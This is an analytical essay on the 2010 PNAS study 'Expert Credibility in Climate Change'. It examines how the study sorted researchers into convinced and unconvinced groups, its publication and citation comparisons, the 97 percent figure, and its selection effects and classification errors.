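# Comparing convinced and unconvinced climate scientists by their publication and citation records

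## What was the 2010 study trying to find out?

In June 2010 the US journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a short paper, *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, by William Anderegg, James Prall, Jacob Harold and Stephen Schneider. They gathered the names of 1,372 researchers with a public position on whether human activity is warming the planet, sorted them into two groups, and compared how much the members of each had published and how often other scientists cited them. The convinced group consisted of researchers who had signed statements supporting the mainstream view or helped to write the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and the unconvinced group of those who had signed statements disputing that view. They interviewed no one. They found few unconvinced researchers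 among the most published, and the papers of those few were cited less often than those of their convinced counterparts.

The paper is a study of people who make claims about the climate, and it contains no temperature records or climate models. It grew out of a public argument in which both sides had started counting such people.

### Petitions and equal airtime

From the early 1990s, opponents of limits on greenhouse gas emissions organised public letters that relied on the number and titles of their signers. The earliest in Prall's catalogue of these letters, *Links to source documents*, is a 1992 statement by 47 atmospheric scientists. The Leipzig Declaration followed in 1995. Open letters to three Canadian prime ministers came later, as did a 2007 letter to the UN Secretary General with 100 signers and the Manhattan Declaration of 2008, whose organisers listed 206 signers as qualified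 experts. In 2009 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, ran a newspaper advertisement with 115 names. The Oregon Petition, which began in 1997, was much larger than any of these. By 2010 its organisers claimed that 31,486 American scientists had signed it, 9,029 of them with doctorates.

A newspaper reader could learn little from a number like that. The organisers of the Oregon Petition published no affiliations, so it was almost impossible to check who the signers were or whether they had ever published anything. Prall left the petition out of his database for this reason. The organisers' own breakdown by field showed 39 climatologists and 112 atmospheric scientists, together under half of one percent of the total. Prall also found dentists and veterinarians on the list, and a few fictional characters whom the organisers removed after public ridicule. The Leipzig Declaration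 had similar problems. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a 2017 psychology paper on misleading arguments, many of the declaration's 105 signatories worked in fields unrelated to climate, and 12 denied having signed.

On the other side, some 212 scientists signed a declaration before the Bali climate negotiations of December 2007, and 1,700 British scientists signed a statement in December 2009. The British statement responded to the release of emails stolen from the University of East Anglia, which critics of climate science presented as proof that researchers had distorted their data. Schneider, by then four decades into his career, spent the following months defending the field against what Stanford Magazine's *Facing the Heat* (2010) described as intense criticism and threats.

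*What do climate scientists think?*, a 2010 post by Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, gives the most direct explanation of why anyone would answer a petition with a statistical study. Opponents of emission cuts had long argued that the science was too uncertain to act on, and the petitions supported that argument by suggesting that eminent scientists disagreed with one another. Schmidt and Steig regarded this as a misleading argument from authority, because nearly everyone in the field accepted the basic points. Claims about what scientists think can be tested, but few scientists reply to surveys, so researchers relied on indirect evidence such as signatures and publication records.

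News reporting made the petitions more effective. Prall complained on his website, *Most-Cited Authors on Climate Science*, that reporters aiming for balance would interview one mainstream scientist and then one sceptic, giving audiences the impression that the profession was evenly split. Something similar happened to him in November 2009, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC interviewed him about the site and followed him with a rebuttal from Lawrence Solomon, author of a book of sympathetic profiles called *The Deniers*. Schneider put much of the blame on newsrooms that had dismissed their science specialists. In Stanford's press release, *Scientific expertise lacking among 'doubters' of climate change, says Stanford-led analysis* (2010), he said he had no objection to journalists quoting far-out opinions as long as they told the audience how far out those opinions were. The public's misperception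 continued after the study. The 2017 psychology paper puts the public's estimate of agreement among climate scientists at between 57 and 67 percent, compared with an actual figure of about 97 percent.

The 2010 study was meant to show readers who cannot judge climate science themselves who has worked on it. In a reply to critics on RealClimate that August, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues pointed out that patients do not read the primary literature on each cancer treatment. They ask an oncologist, trust what most oncologists think over what any single one thinks, and give little weight to a cardiologist's view of chemotherapy. Schneider, who had both a heart arrhythmia and cancer, made the same point in *Interview with Stephen Schneider on climate science expert credibility study*, which Piltz and Ryvola (2010) published in July. He said he would not take questions about his heart medicine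 to his cancer doctor.

### The IPCC finding

The authors sorted researchers into two groups by whether they were convinced or unconvinced of a claim in the IPCC Fourth Assessment Report. The report concluded that most of the rise in average global temperature since the mid-20th century was "very likely due to the observed increase in anthropogenic greenhouse gas concentrations" (IPCC, 2007), where "anthropogenic" means caused by humans.

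The wording is narrower than the public argument was. "Most" means more than half, so a scientist who thought that humans had caused a third of the warming would reject the finding while still accepting that humans warm the climate. The claim also covers only the decades since about 1950. In the synthesis volume of the same assessment, the IPCC (2007) defined "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent. In its previous assessment, in 2001, the IPCC used only "likely", which on the same scale means above 66 percent. A researcher could therefore have accepted the 2001 sentence and thought the 2007 one too confident. The IPCC has since become more certain, and its *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* of 2021 describes human warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land as "unequivocal".

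The authors did not ask anyone about this sentence, though. They inferred each person's view from documents that person had signed or authored, and those documents also covered other things. The IPCC finding covers only the cause, whereas Prall describes the mainstream statements in his catalogue as claiming that the climate is changing, that humans are a major cause, and that governments should cut emissions promptly.

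### Why count papers and citations?

Scientists list in each paper the earlier studies it draws on, and each listing is called a citation. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, explains that researchers may cite a study because they are using its methods or confirming its results, and sometimes because they are challenging its findings. The total number of citations to a person's work is a rough measure of how much attention other researchers have paid to it.

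Universities use such counts because the people who appoint a professor can seldom read everything the candidates have written, and may not be specialists in the same subject. A long list of publications suggests that a candidate's work has repeatedly passed peer review, in which other specialists vet a paper before a journal accepts it. Citations suggest that someone found the work worth using or answering. In the Stanford press release, Anderegg called the two counts "standard academic metrics used when universities are making hiring or tenure decisions" (tenure is a permanent post). The practice has spread beyond appointments. *Political expression of academics on Twitter*, a 2025 paper, used citations to an academic's recent work as a stand-in for credibility, and compared each person only with others in the same field because citation habits differ between disciplines.

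The 2010 study used one publication count and one citation count for each researcher. The first was the number of works that a Google Scholar search returned for the researcher's name together with the word "climate". The authors called this "expertise", but "climate publication count" is a plainer name. The second was the number of citations to the researcher's four most-cited papers in any field. The authors called this "prominence", but it can also be called "top-four citations".

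Schneider defended these measures forcefully in his interview with Piltz. He argued that citations distinguish a meaningless paper from one with real clout, and that a poor paper can collect them only by making a big error. This is too strong. Piltz had just suggested to him that citations also accumulate because people with similar views cite one another, and because a paper with a dozen authors adds to the totals of all twelve. Schneider's better answer was that no metric is perfect and that he was looking for a preponderance of evidence. Prall was more modest about his own figures, offering them "for what it's worth". Schmidt and Steig thought the resulting rankings were reasonable as long as nobody made much of small differences, and noted that the known faults of citation statistics mostly affect comparisons across fields.

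An appointments committee counts papers and citations to find out whether a candidate is a productive researcher, and it usually also reads some of the work and takes references. Anderegg and his co-authors used the counts for a different purpose, to help outsiders decide whose testimony to take seriously on one particular question. The counts serve the first purpose tolerably well, which is some reason to try them for the second but doesn't show that they will work.

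### The authors and the route to publication

Anderegg, the lead author, was a doctoral student in biology at Stanford University. The data came from Prall, who worked in computer support at the University of Toronto. "I'm not an academic," he wrote on his site. He had a degree in political science and philosophy and had followed climate science in his spare time for years, usually taking or auditing one university course a semester. Tired of the weight that reporters gave to sceptics, he began looking up well-known climate scientists on Google Scholar. He recorded the citations to each scientist's four most-cited papers, then looked up the co-authors. He also added people who had signed petitions on either side. By 2010 the site covered more than 2,400 people, and the PNAS paper used only some of them.

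Harold worked at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large American philanthropy that paid for part of the study. Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, was the senior scientist of the four. He edited the journal *Climatic Change* and had long worked on IPCC assessments. He died on 19 July 2010, four weeks after the paper appeared online, and his co-authors finished the reply to critics without him.

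None of the four authors was neutral, and Prall and Schneider were open about their opinion of the sceptics. Their views could have influenced which statements they included, whom they left out for having published too little, and what they counted, so a sceptical reader should look hardest at those choices. They could not alter who had signed the Manhattan Declaration or how many papers Google Scholar listed under a name.

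Schneider submitted the paper as a "contributed" article. Members of the National Academy of Sciences could use this route to send PNAS their own work with reviews they had arranged themselves, which gave them more say over their reviewers than most journals allow. The journal's editorial board made the final decision. According to Anderegg and colleagues, three social scientists reviewed the paper in two rounds, the board added comments, and the authors wrote three drafts in response.

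### Agreement, records and truth

Much of the dispute that followed came from confusing three questions. How many experts agree that humans have caused most of the recent warming? How strong are the scientific records of those who agree and those who do not? Who is right?

Most researchers in a field can accept a claim that its most cited researchers reject. Suppose 90 of a field's 100 researchers accept a claim and 10 reject it. Agreement is 90 percent whether those ten are the most cited people in the field or have hardly worked in it. Neither the level of agreement nor the dissenters' record settles whether the claim is true, which depends on the climate or whatever else the field studies.

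The authors designed their study to answer the second question. They compared the records of people who had already taken sides, and in their August reply they called it a "credibility" study that could not represent scientists who had signed nothing. Yet their best-known figure looks like an answer to the first question. Of the 100 most-published researchers in the sample, 97 percent were in the convinced group, and in the press release Anderegg hoped that this would "put to rest" the notion that scientists disagree. The sample included only people who had declared a position by signature or authorship, so the figure equals the level of agreement among all leading climate scientists only if those who had not declared one hold similar views. The authors believed that they do, and cited surveys by other researchers in support.

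On the third question, a critic named Aarstad objected in a letter to PNAS that the dominant view among climate scientists might later turn out to be wrong. In *Reply to Aarstad*, Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) did not claim otherwise. They answered that governments facing a risk have to act on the best assessment available and cannot wait to learn whether it was right. The reply is sensible, but it shifts the question from whether the experts are right to whether it is prudent to rely on them. How the two are linked is a question for philosophers as much as for climatologists. Finnur Dellsén takes the near-universal endorsement of human-caused warming as a clear reason for non-experts to believe in it, and argues that a consensus with some dissenters is often better evidence for a layperson than complete unanimity.

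What to do about warming is a separate question. Schmidt and Steig accepted that the convinced group had stronger credentials but added that this did not show whose policy was correct, since a person can accept the science and still oppose cutting emissions. Schneider agreed in principle, telling Piltz that every citizen's opinion on policy counts as much as a climatologist's. But he admitted that his data could not separate views on the science from views on policy. Most of those who signed statements doubting the science were also arguing against climate policy, and he said no petition separated the two.

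## How was the comparison made, and what did it show?

Anderegg and his co-authors began with 903 names on the convinced side and 472 on the unconvinced side. Three people appeared on both, so the total was 1,372. In their August reply, Anderegg and colleagues explained that two of the three had unwittingly added themselves to a statement they did not support. The authors kept all three in both groups, which hardly matters in a sample of this size.

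### From 1,372 names to 908

The authors ran two Google Scholar searches for each researcher between December 2008 and July 2009, using the person's initials and surname. They added the word "climate" to one search to count climate publications. They used the other to find citation counts for the researcher's four most-cited works, which Google Scholar listed first. The authors checked that these four works belonged to the right person, but they could not check every item in the climate publication counts, which ran to hundreds of results for some names.

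The authors then excluded everyone with fewer than 20 climate publications, the minimum they had set in advance for counting someone as a climate researcher. This removed 379 of the 472 unconvinced and 86 of the 903 convinced. It left 908 people, 817 convinced and 93 unconvinced, with two still in both groups.

The cutoff of 20 climate publications excluded about 80 percent of the unconvinced, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the convinced. Twenty was a low threshold because the search counted any work under a researcher's name that mentioned climate, so most of the people who signed statements against the IPCC's conclusions had written little on the subject. The cutoff also favored the unconvinced in the later comparisons, because it left only the most-published fifth of their group to be compared with more than nine-tenths of the convinced.

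### Publications and citations in each group

After ranking the 908 by climate publication count, the authors compared the two groups on both measures.

| Measure (researchers with at least 20 climate publications) | Convinced | Unconvinced |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | 817 | 93 |
| Mean climate publication count | 119 | 60 |
| Median climate publication count | 84 | 34 |
| Mean climate publication count, 50 most-published in each group | 408 | 89 |
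| Mean citations per paper, top four papers | 172 | 105 |
| Mean citations per paper, without the top paper | 133 | 84 |

A few very prolific people raise the mean publication counts in both groups, so the medians better describe the typical member. The median convinced researcher had about two and a half times as many climate publications as the median unconvinced one. The citation gap was smaller. Kirshenbaum (2010), in *'Doubters' of Climate Change Lack Scientific Expertise*, relayed a press summary that put it at 64 percent (172 citations versus 105).

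One famous paper can distort a citation average, particularly if it is often cited for being wrong. The authors therefore repeated the comparison without each person's most-cited paper, and the convinced were still ahead by 58 percent. The two sets of averages imply that the top papers averaged about 289 citations for the convinced and 168 for the unconvinced. Prall had tried to avoid the same distortion on his website, *Most-Cited Authors on Climate Science*, by ranking people on the citations to their fourth most-cited paper. He admitted that this underrated the NASA climatologist James Hansen, who came 24th.

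The comparison of the top 50 people from each side, 408 publications against 89, is the most dramatic in the study and the least fair. The authors used equal numbers to offset the difference in size between the groups, but 50 people are 6 percent of the convinced and 54 percent of the unconvinced. Even if both groups had the same spread of records, the top 6 percent of one would look far stronger than the top 54 percent of the other.

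A comparison that favors the unconvinced still shows the convinced ahead. The 767 convinced researchers outside their group's 50 most-published members average about 100 climate publications, more than the 89 averaged by the top 50 of the unconvinced. So the gap does not depend on a few highly published researchers, though comparing the top 50 of each group, 408 to 89, exaggerates it.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

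The study's best-known figure describes only the top of the ranking. The unconvinced share depends heavily on how far down the list one goes.

| Set of researchers | Unconvinced | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,372 names | 472 | 34% |
| The 908 with at least 20 climate publications | 93 | 10% |
| 200 most-published | 5 | 2.5% |
| 100 most-published | 3 | 3% |
| 50 most-published | 1 | 2% |

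If researchers' positions were unrelated to how much they had published, about 10 percent of each top group would be unconvinced: 20 of the top 200, ten of the top 100 and five of the top 50. The actual numbers were much lower, at five, three and one. The differences between those shares (2.5, 3 and 2 percent) are not meaningful, because a single person can produce them. The one unconvinced researcher in the top 50 had signed a statement in 1992 and later complained that Anderegg and colleagues had misclassified him. They replied that moving him would strengthen their result, because it would leave nobody unconvinced in the top 50.

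In the paper, the authors warned readers not to infer from their list what proportion of all climate scientists was convinced. The sizes of the two groups depended partly on which lists they had time to process. Prall explained in *Links to source documents* that he had not used several long statements from the mainstream side because he could not look up citations for so many signers. One statement had 1,700 names, and adding them all would have lowered the unconvinced share of the database from 34 percent to well under 20 percent.

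Some early coverage ignored the warning. Kirshenbaum introduced the study as data "showing how few climate scientists doubt the existence of climate change", which is a claim about the whole profession. The researchers had also sorted people by their views on what is causing climate change, not whether it is happening. The shares in the top ranks depend less on who was included than the 34 percent does, because adding thousands of little-published signers to either side would not change the top 100. Adding prominent researchers who had signed nothing could still change it.

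### How much did the two groups overlap?

With averages of 119 and 60, the two groups could overlap a great deal or hardly at all. The paper's significance tests contain the information needed to determine the overlap, but the paper does not work it out.

They used the Mann–Whitney test, which depends only on the order of the values, so a few very large counts cannot dominate the result. The test compares every convinced researcher with every unconvinced one, which gives 817 × 93 = 75,981 pairs. The test statistic is the number of pairs in which the convinced researcher has the higher count, with ties counting as half. If the two groups had the same distribution of counts, the statistic would be close to half the number of pairs, about 37,990. For climate publications, they reported a statistic of 57,020 and a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁴ that so large a difference would arise by chance.

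Dividing the statistic by the number of pairs turns it into something easier to interpret:

57,020 / (817 × 93) ≈ 0.75

A randomly chosen convinced researcher therefore has more climate publications than a randomly chosen unconvinced one about 75 percent of the time. For top-four citations, the statistic was 50,710, which gives about 67 percent. Both percentages are new calculations from the published statistics and do not appear in the paper.

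Anyone who picked the convinced researcher in every such pair would thus be wrong one time in four on publications and one time in three on citations. The probability of less than 10⁻¹⁴ measures how hard it is to attribute the difference to chance, not its size, and with 908 people even a moderate difference is very hard to attribute to chance. It also doesn't rule out that the way names were added to each group produced the difference.

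The overlap is among researchers with at least 20 climate publications. When the citation comparison also included those with fewer, the statistic was about 350,000 out of 426,216 possible pairs, or 82 percent. The top 50 researchers in each group had almost no overlap in publications, with a statistic of 2,455 out of 2,500, or 98 percent, though that comparison has the fault already described. Among the 908, the records clearly distinguish the groups but are a rather poor guide to which group an individual belongs to. A reader who wants to know whether a particular dissenter has worked seriously on climate would do better to look that person up than to rely on the group average.

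### Freeman Dyson and the difference between the two measures

Freeman Dyson, a well-known physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, signed four of the dissenting statements. Prall's table in *Most-Cited Authors on Climate Science* credits him with 23 climate works and 749, 480, 404 and 318 citations to his four most-cited papers, but Prall described his field as "particle physics (not climate related)".

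With 23 works, Dyson would have just cleared the minimum of 20, and he was well below even the unconvinced median of 34. His top papers, however, averaged 488 citations, nearly three times the convinced average of 172. In Prall's table, sorted by fourth most-cited paper, Dyson came 93rd overall, ahead of many leading climatologists. In *Skeptical Authors on Climate Science*, Prall ranked only the dissenters, by number of climate works, and Dyson came 75th. If the study's dataset held the same figures for him, his citations alone raised the unconvinced average from about 101 to 105.

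A researcher can also have many publications but relatively few citations. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the Cato Institute, has 304 climate works on Prall's list of dissenters, the second-highest total there, but his four most-cited papers have only 108, 60, 56 and 49 citations. The convinced side, too, included eminent scientists from outside the field, such as the British geneticist John Sulston, who signed the Bali declaration. Prall found no climate works by him, but his top paper had 6,468 citations. The 20-publication minimum kept him out of the main comparison.

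Top-four citations therefore measure a scientist's standing in science as a whole, including work unrelated to climate. The authors deliberately chose this measure to include prominent researchers from outside the field. This favoured the dissenters, several of whom had made their names in physics. Lippard (2009), in *Who are the climate change skeptics?*, examined people connected with the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank that published sceptical work on climate. He found only one climate scientist among them, Roy Spencer, but also a highly cited particle physicist, William Happer. Convinced researchers were ahead on citations even though the dissenters' physics papers counted in full.

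The climate publication count is also an imperfect measure of expertise. The dissenters with more than 20 climate works on Prall's list include a specialist in tuna ecology and an agricultural economist who studied deforestation. Many of the highly ranked people in his wider table were ecologists who studied how plants respond to a changing climate, and they could be authorities on that without special knowledge of why the climate is warming.

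### Errors in the counts

Shared names were the most serious technical problem. Journals usually print an author's initials and surname, so a search for a common name also returns other people's work. Prall explained on his site that he looked through the first few screens of results, wrote a search to exclude the wrong people, and accepted the total if he saw no more of them in the first 30 results. For some names he gave up and entered no total. Searching for full first names did not solve the problem, because it could miss some of the right person's papers.

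His tables show how unstable the totals were. Hansen has 146 climate works in a version from early 2010 and 1,040 in the later *climate authors NEW table*, although the citation counts for three of his top four papers are the same in both. The total for John Houghton, a former co-chair of the IPCC's scientific working group, fell from 890 to 546. Neither man can have gained or lost hundreds of publications within a year or so, so the searches must have caused the changes. The ten highest totals in the later table include those of people named Mitchell, Allen, Collins, Jackson, Parker, Harrison, Hughes and Jones, as one would expect if common surnames were inflating the counts.

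These tables were not the study's dataset, as its authors pointed out, so they can't be used to identify which of the 908 had a wrong total. They do suggest which results are more reliable. Misattributed papers would have most distorted the average of 408 for the top 50 convinced researchers. A greatly inflated total is more likely to occur in a group of 817 than in a group of 93, and selecting the highest totals favors the worst errors as well as the most productive scientists. Medians and rank comparisons are much less affected. If the errors were equally common in both groups, they would mostly make the groups look more alike, so the true overlap would be somewhat smaller than the 75 percent figure implies.

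The citation figures were more reliable because the researchers checked who had written each of the four papers, but they could still be wrong. Lippard gave 129 citations in December 2009 for the fourth most-cited paper of Roger Pielke Sr., a meteorologist among the unconvinced. Prall's two tables list 354 and then 494. New citations cannot explain such a large rise in so short a time. Most likely, the earlier search had missed some of his papers.

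Google Scholar also returns editorials, letters to journals and other pieces that aren't peer reviewed. Schmidt and Steig noted that Prall had used it instead of the ISI index, which was then the standard source for citation statistics but covers a narrower range of journals. Anderegg and colleagues thought Google Scholar's broader coverage was the safer choice because it credited both groups with more publications and included journals openly receptive to views outside the mainstream. Neither index could settle the separate dispute over whether journals had kept dissenters' papers out altogether.

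Checking names does not correct for self-citation, or for the mutual citation among like-minded researchers that Piltz had raised with Schneider. The authors conceded that they could not measure either habit, but argued that both should matter less in a large sample and that they had no reason to expect more self-citation on one side than on the other. This is a fair answer if the concern is individual vanity or small groups of friends. It is weaker if convinced researchers as a whole favor citing one another, because a larger sample does not dilute a preference that most of the field shares.

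Joint authorship had a more visible effect. Six prominent climate researchers (Houghton, Kevin Trenberth, Gerald Meehl, Mike Hulme, Linda Mearns and Susan Solomon) each have a work with exactly 1,223 citations among their top four papers. It is almost certainly the same work, which the six wrote with others. It may be an IPCC volume, since Prall mentions IPCC reports among the works he came across. If so, some researchers entered the convinced group because of the IPCC, which also raised their citation scores. The comparison that leaves out each researcher's top paper removes this work for five of the six.

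### Would other choices have changed the result?

The authors repeated the analysis with minimums of 10 and 40 climate publications instead of 20, and reported that the differences between the groups barely changed and remained statistically strong. This check is useful for the averages, which a different minimum could easily have shifted. It was unnecessary for the 97 percent figure, because everyone in the top 100 has far more than 40 publications and stays there under all three minimums. The share of unconvinced researchers in the whole sample does change with the minimum, as the fall from 34 to 10 percent shows.

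Anderegg and colleagues also reran the comparison without relying on IPCC authorship, counting researchers as convinced only if they had signed one of the supporting statements. In their August reply, they described the results as similar to the published ones but gave no numbers, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap remained.

Schmidt and Steig suggested the h-index as another basis for ranking. A researcher has an h-index of 30 if 30 of their papers have at least 30 citations each. Using it would reward a long run of solid papers and give little weight to a handful of famous ones, but it requires a reliable list of everything a person has written. Such a list was hard to get from Google Scholar because researchers can share names. The authors had avoided counting researchers' total publications across all fields for the same reason.

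The last obvious source of distortion is age, because people who have worked longer have had more time to publish and to collect citations. The authors found the year of the doctorate for about 60 percent of the researchers. The average year was 1977 for the unconvinced and 1987 for the convinced, so the unconvinced had weaker records despite having had, on average, ten more years to build them. Dividing each group's mean publication count by the years from its average doctorate to 2009 gives roughly 5.4 climate publications a year for the convinced and 1.9 for the unconvinced.

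Those rates are crude. Many of the unconvinced had retired and some had died, so not all of their extra years were working years. Climate research also grew quickly after the 1980s, so a scientist who trained in 1987 entered a field with more journals, larger teams of co-authors and more colleagues to cite their work. The age gap probably helped the unconvinced less than a simple count of years implies, but it is hard to see how it could have put the younger group ahead on both measures.

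## Were the two groups comparable?

The two groups were selected in different ways. Of the 903 convinced researchers, 619 had contributed to the physical-science volume of the IPCC's 2007 report, and the IPCC recruits contributors for their research on the subject of a chapter. Most of the unconvinced researchers had signed public statements, whose organisers accepted signatures from particle physicists, mining geologists and economists as well as climatologists.

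Prall's *Links to source documents* lists all the sources. The convinced group came from the IPCC volume and four statements: the Bali declaration, with 212 signers; two letters from members of the Canadian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society, with 120 and 130 signers; and a letter from 37 scientists protesting against errors in *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film shown on Britain's Channel 4 in 2007. The unconvinced group came from nine letters, declarations and advertisements, and three reports that sceptics wrote as rivals to the IPCC's. These 12 documents carry about 800 names, but many people signed more than one.

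Prall also lists the film's 17 interviewees as a source for the unconvinced group. In their August reply, Anderegg and colleagues said the group was drawn entirely from statements that people had voluntarily signed, which is not quite right for interviewees or for contributors to a report. One interviewee, Carl Wunsch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had not known the film's editorial stance and protested when it came out. Prall recorded Wunsch's disagreement in his *Notes on open letters and declarations on climate change*.

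### How selection alone can widen a gap

A selection effect is a difference between groups caused by how their members were chosen. It can create a gap in publication records even when opinion and output are unrelated.

In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, 1,000 have 150 publications each and the other 9,000 have 30 each. Dissenters are equally common in both groups. Petition signers come from the whole field, so signers on either side average 42 publications. The convinced group has 900 members: 300 signers and 600 people who wrote an official assessment, all of whom were recruited from the prolific 1,000 and counted as convinced. This group averages 114 publications, while the dissenting signers average 42. Requiring at least 20 publications would not change these averages, because everyone in the field has more than that.

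The study's averages were 119 and 60, a smaller ratio than in this invented field, so selection alone could in principle have produced them.

The real pools certainly differed widely. In mid-2009, Prall counted a median of 93 climate publications for contributors to the IPCC volume and two for signers of dissenting statements. The study's minimum of 20 removed most of the signers who had never worked on climate, but the convinced group still had the advantage of including IPCC authors, who had been picked for their research. After the minimum had removed its least-published members, the whole convinced group had a median of 84. Since the IPCC contributors had a median of 93 even before that removal, the convinced researchers who were included only because they had signed a statement must have had a median below 84. The IPCC authors therefore raised the group's figures, and how much they did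 so depends on how the signers compare on their own.

### The rerun with signers only

Anderegg and colleagues gave no figures for their rerun with signers only, which they described as producing similar results, but other numbers in their reply give the size of its convinced group. Of the 619 IPCC contributors, 117 had also signed a supporting statement, so the number of signers was:

903 − 619 + 117 = 401

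Of the 903 convinced researchers, 502 were in the group only because they had worked on the IPCC volume. The other 401 had signed at least one of the four statements, which fits the total of 499 signatures, since some people signed twice.

The rerun is the best reply to the selection objection, and it makes it unlikely that IPCC authors account for the whole gap. But "similar" could mean a convinced average of 110 or 85. The rerun also kept the 117 IPCC authors who had signed something, and they made up 29 percent of the signers.

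Even the signers came from different pools. The Bali declaration was an open letter from climate scientists, and the Canadian letters came from a society of meteorologists and oceanographers. One of the dissenting documents was a letter to the American Physical Society. Prall's *Skeptical Authors on Climate Science* shows that some signers of that letter worked on quarks, gamma-ray bursts and superconductors and had no climate publications. The Leipzig Declaration's signers included a specialist in plant chemistry and another in biomaterials. Prall had no time to process the supporting statements closest to these in breadth, such as a 2008 letter signed by 1,700 American scientists and economists. Adding that letter would probably have brought many people with few climate publications into the convinced group.

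But some of Prall's omissions favoured the unconvinced. He left out a 2003 letter to the US Congress with 1,011 signers, many of them senior climate scientists. A partial check showed that at least ten of the 100 people with the most climate publications on his website had signed it. Among the dissenters, he left out 25 television weather reporters who had signed the Leipzig Declaration and members of the public who had endorsed the Manhattan Declaration. This kept some very low scores out of the unconvinced group's results, at least in the figures that included people below the minimum.

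Anderegg and colleagues had no single roster, such as the membership of one scientific society, from which to draw both groups. A cleaner design would be to find out what everyone on such a roster thinks and then compare their records.

### Inferring opinions from authorship and signatures

Counting IPCC contributors as convinced assumes that people who help write a report accept its main finding. Anderegg and colleagues acknowledged this assumption and defended it, arguing that the contributors had produced a volume that presents the evidence as convincing, and that anyone who rejected its most fundamental conclusions would probably have stepped down. Prall's table marks Paul Reiter, a specialist in insect-borne disease, as having resigned from an earlier assessment, published in 2001.

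The contributors' other signatures also support the assumption. Of the contributors, 117 had signed a supporting statement, and only one appeared on the dissenting side. He was probably John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, who measures temperatures by satellite. Prall lists him as both a lead author of the 2007 volume and an interviewee in the Channel 4 film.

That leaves about 500 contributors who had signed nothing. Prall warned that contributors to the US government's climate assessments might not endorse what colleagues had written in other sections. He rejected the same worry about the IPCC because its authors scrutinise the wording repeatedly until they reach a consensus. That scrutiny makes it unlikely that many contributors flatly rejected the finding on human causes. It is weaker evidence that each of them had examined the finding, since someone who wrote a few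 paragraphs on snow cover did not need to study the chapter on what was warming the planet.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, criticized the assumption on his blog the day the paper came out. He pointed out that the paper put James Hansen on the side of the IPCC consensus although Hansen had openly disagreed with parts of it. The example fails because Hansen accepted the one finding that separated the groups. Pielke also wrongly wrote that researchers could be classed as unconvinced merely for appearing on a list of sceptics kept by the staff of Senator James Inhofe, an opponent of emission cuts. Prall's website tagged those names, but the study did not use the list.

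A related complaint concerned scientists who had declared no position. Anderegg and colleagues, who had conceded that the study could not represent them, replied that some employers forbid their staff to sign public statements and that "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided." Both points are reasonable, but the study treated undeclared scientists differently depending on their views. Researchers who accepted the consensus but never signed anything could still enter the convinced group by contributing to the IPCC volume. Quiet doubters had almost no way into the unconvinced group, and any who had contributed to the IPCC volume counted as convinced. The unconvinced group was therefore mostly people willing to campaign, and the data don't show whether quieter doubters had better records.

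The statements also mixed science with policy, as Schneider had admitted. Prall describes the dissenting statements as sceptical of the IPCC's findings, of climate science generally or of the consensus, "and/or" opposed to cutting emissions. Someone who accepted that humans had caused most of the warming but thought emission cuts a waste of money could have signed one. The Bali signers urged negotiators to set strong targets, and a scientist who agreed with them about the cause could still have declined to sign.

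Schmidt and Steig thought the letters were probably valid tests of political preference, but they were less sure that every signer believed every sentence. Their example was Richard Lindzen, an MIT meteorologist and one of the best-known dissenters. One statement implied that nobody could attribute climate change to humans unless it exceeded all known natural variation. By that standard, sea level would have to rise by more than 120 metres before anyone could blame humans for it. Schmidt and Steig doubted that Lindzen believed this.

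Anderegg and colleagues answered that simple categories can be useful even when opinion is complicated, and compared theirs to "Democrat" and "Republican". They also argued that the groups must differ starkly, because only one of the 1,372 people legitimately belonged to both. The small overlap shows that the statements divided people into two camps, but not that the camps disagreed about the cause of warming, since hardly anyone signs petitions on both sides of any political fight. The comparison with party labels is apt, though perhaps not in the way they intended, because party membership predicts a person's view on a given question fairly well, but the prediction is still wrong for many individuals.

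### Counting only specialists in attribution

Some critics said the only relevant experts were those who work on "detection and attribution", the study of whether the climate has changed beyond its natural variability and what caused the change. By that standard, the many ecologists and glaciologists in the convinced group did not qualify.

Anderegg and colleagues accepted that the stricter rule would shrink the convinced group substantially, but wrote that it would also reduce the unconvinced group almost to nothing, because they knew of virtually no one in it who published on attribution. They also disputed the rule. Much of the case for human-caused warming comes from the physics of the greenhouse effect, which scientists worked out long before the first attribution studies, and some ecologists had done attribution work using changes in plants and animals. Applying the rule would also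 have required them to judge each person's specialty, and they wanted to avoid subjective decisions.

The critics were right about who knows most about the exact sentence in the IPCC report. But their rule would not have helped the dissenters, and it would have left too few of them to compare average records. The remaining finding would have been that almost all scientists who study the causes of warming accept the IPCC's conclusion. That is arguably more informative than any of the study's averages, but the authors based it on their own knowledge of the field, not on a count.

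### Roger Pielke Sr. and the statements of the 1990s

The most awkward case was Roger Pielke Sr., a meteorologist at the University of Colorado. He comes first in Prall's table of dissenters, with 460 climate publications, and the only statement listed for him is the one that 47 atmospheric scientists signed in 1992. When a reporter asked him about the study, he replied, "I am not a 'climate skeptic'." According to his son, a political scientist, he had long argued that the IPCC underestimated human influence on the climate because it paid too little attention to influences other than carbon dioxide.

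His 1992 signature could not have been a judgment on a report that appeared 15 years later. Anderegg and colleagues defended using old statements to make the list as complete as possible without judging anyone's opinions themselves. The arithmetic also supports their claim that moving him would strengthen their result. If the study's dataset held the same figures as Prall's table, removing him would lower the unconvinced group's average from 60 climate publications to about 56, and the average citations for its members' four most-cited papers from 105 per paper to about 99.

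The classification put its most-published dissenter on the wrong side, so it may also have misplaced others whom nobody checked. Prall's table allows a rough test. At least 14 of the dissenters with 20 or more climate publications, including Pielke, are listed only for statements from 1992 or 1995, before the IPCC had called human causes even "likely". Some of them may have changed their minds as the evidence grew, and some had died by 2010. The 14 average 67 climate publications, or 37 without Pielke. Dropping all 14 would leave the average for the unconvinced almost unchanged, at about 59, so the old statements did not create the gap between the groups, even though they are a poor guide to what individuals thought in 2010.

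### "Denier", "sceptic" and "unconvinced"

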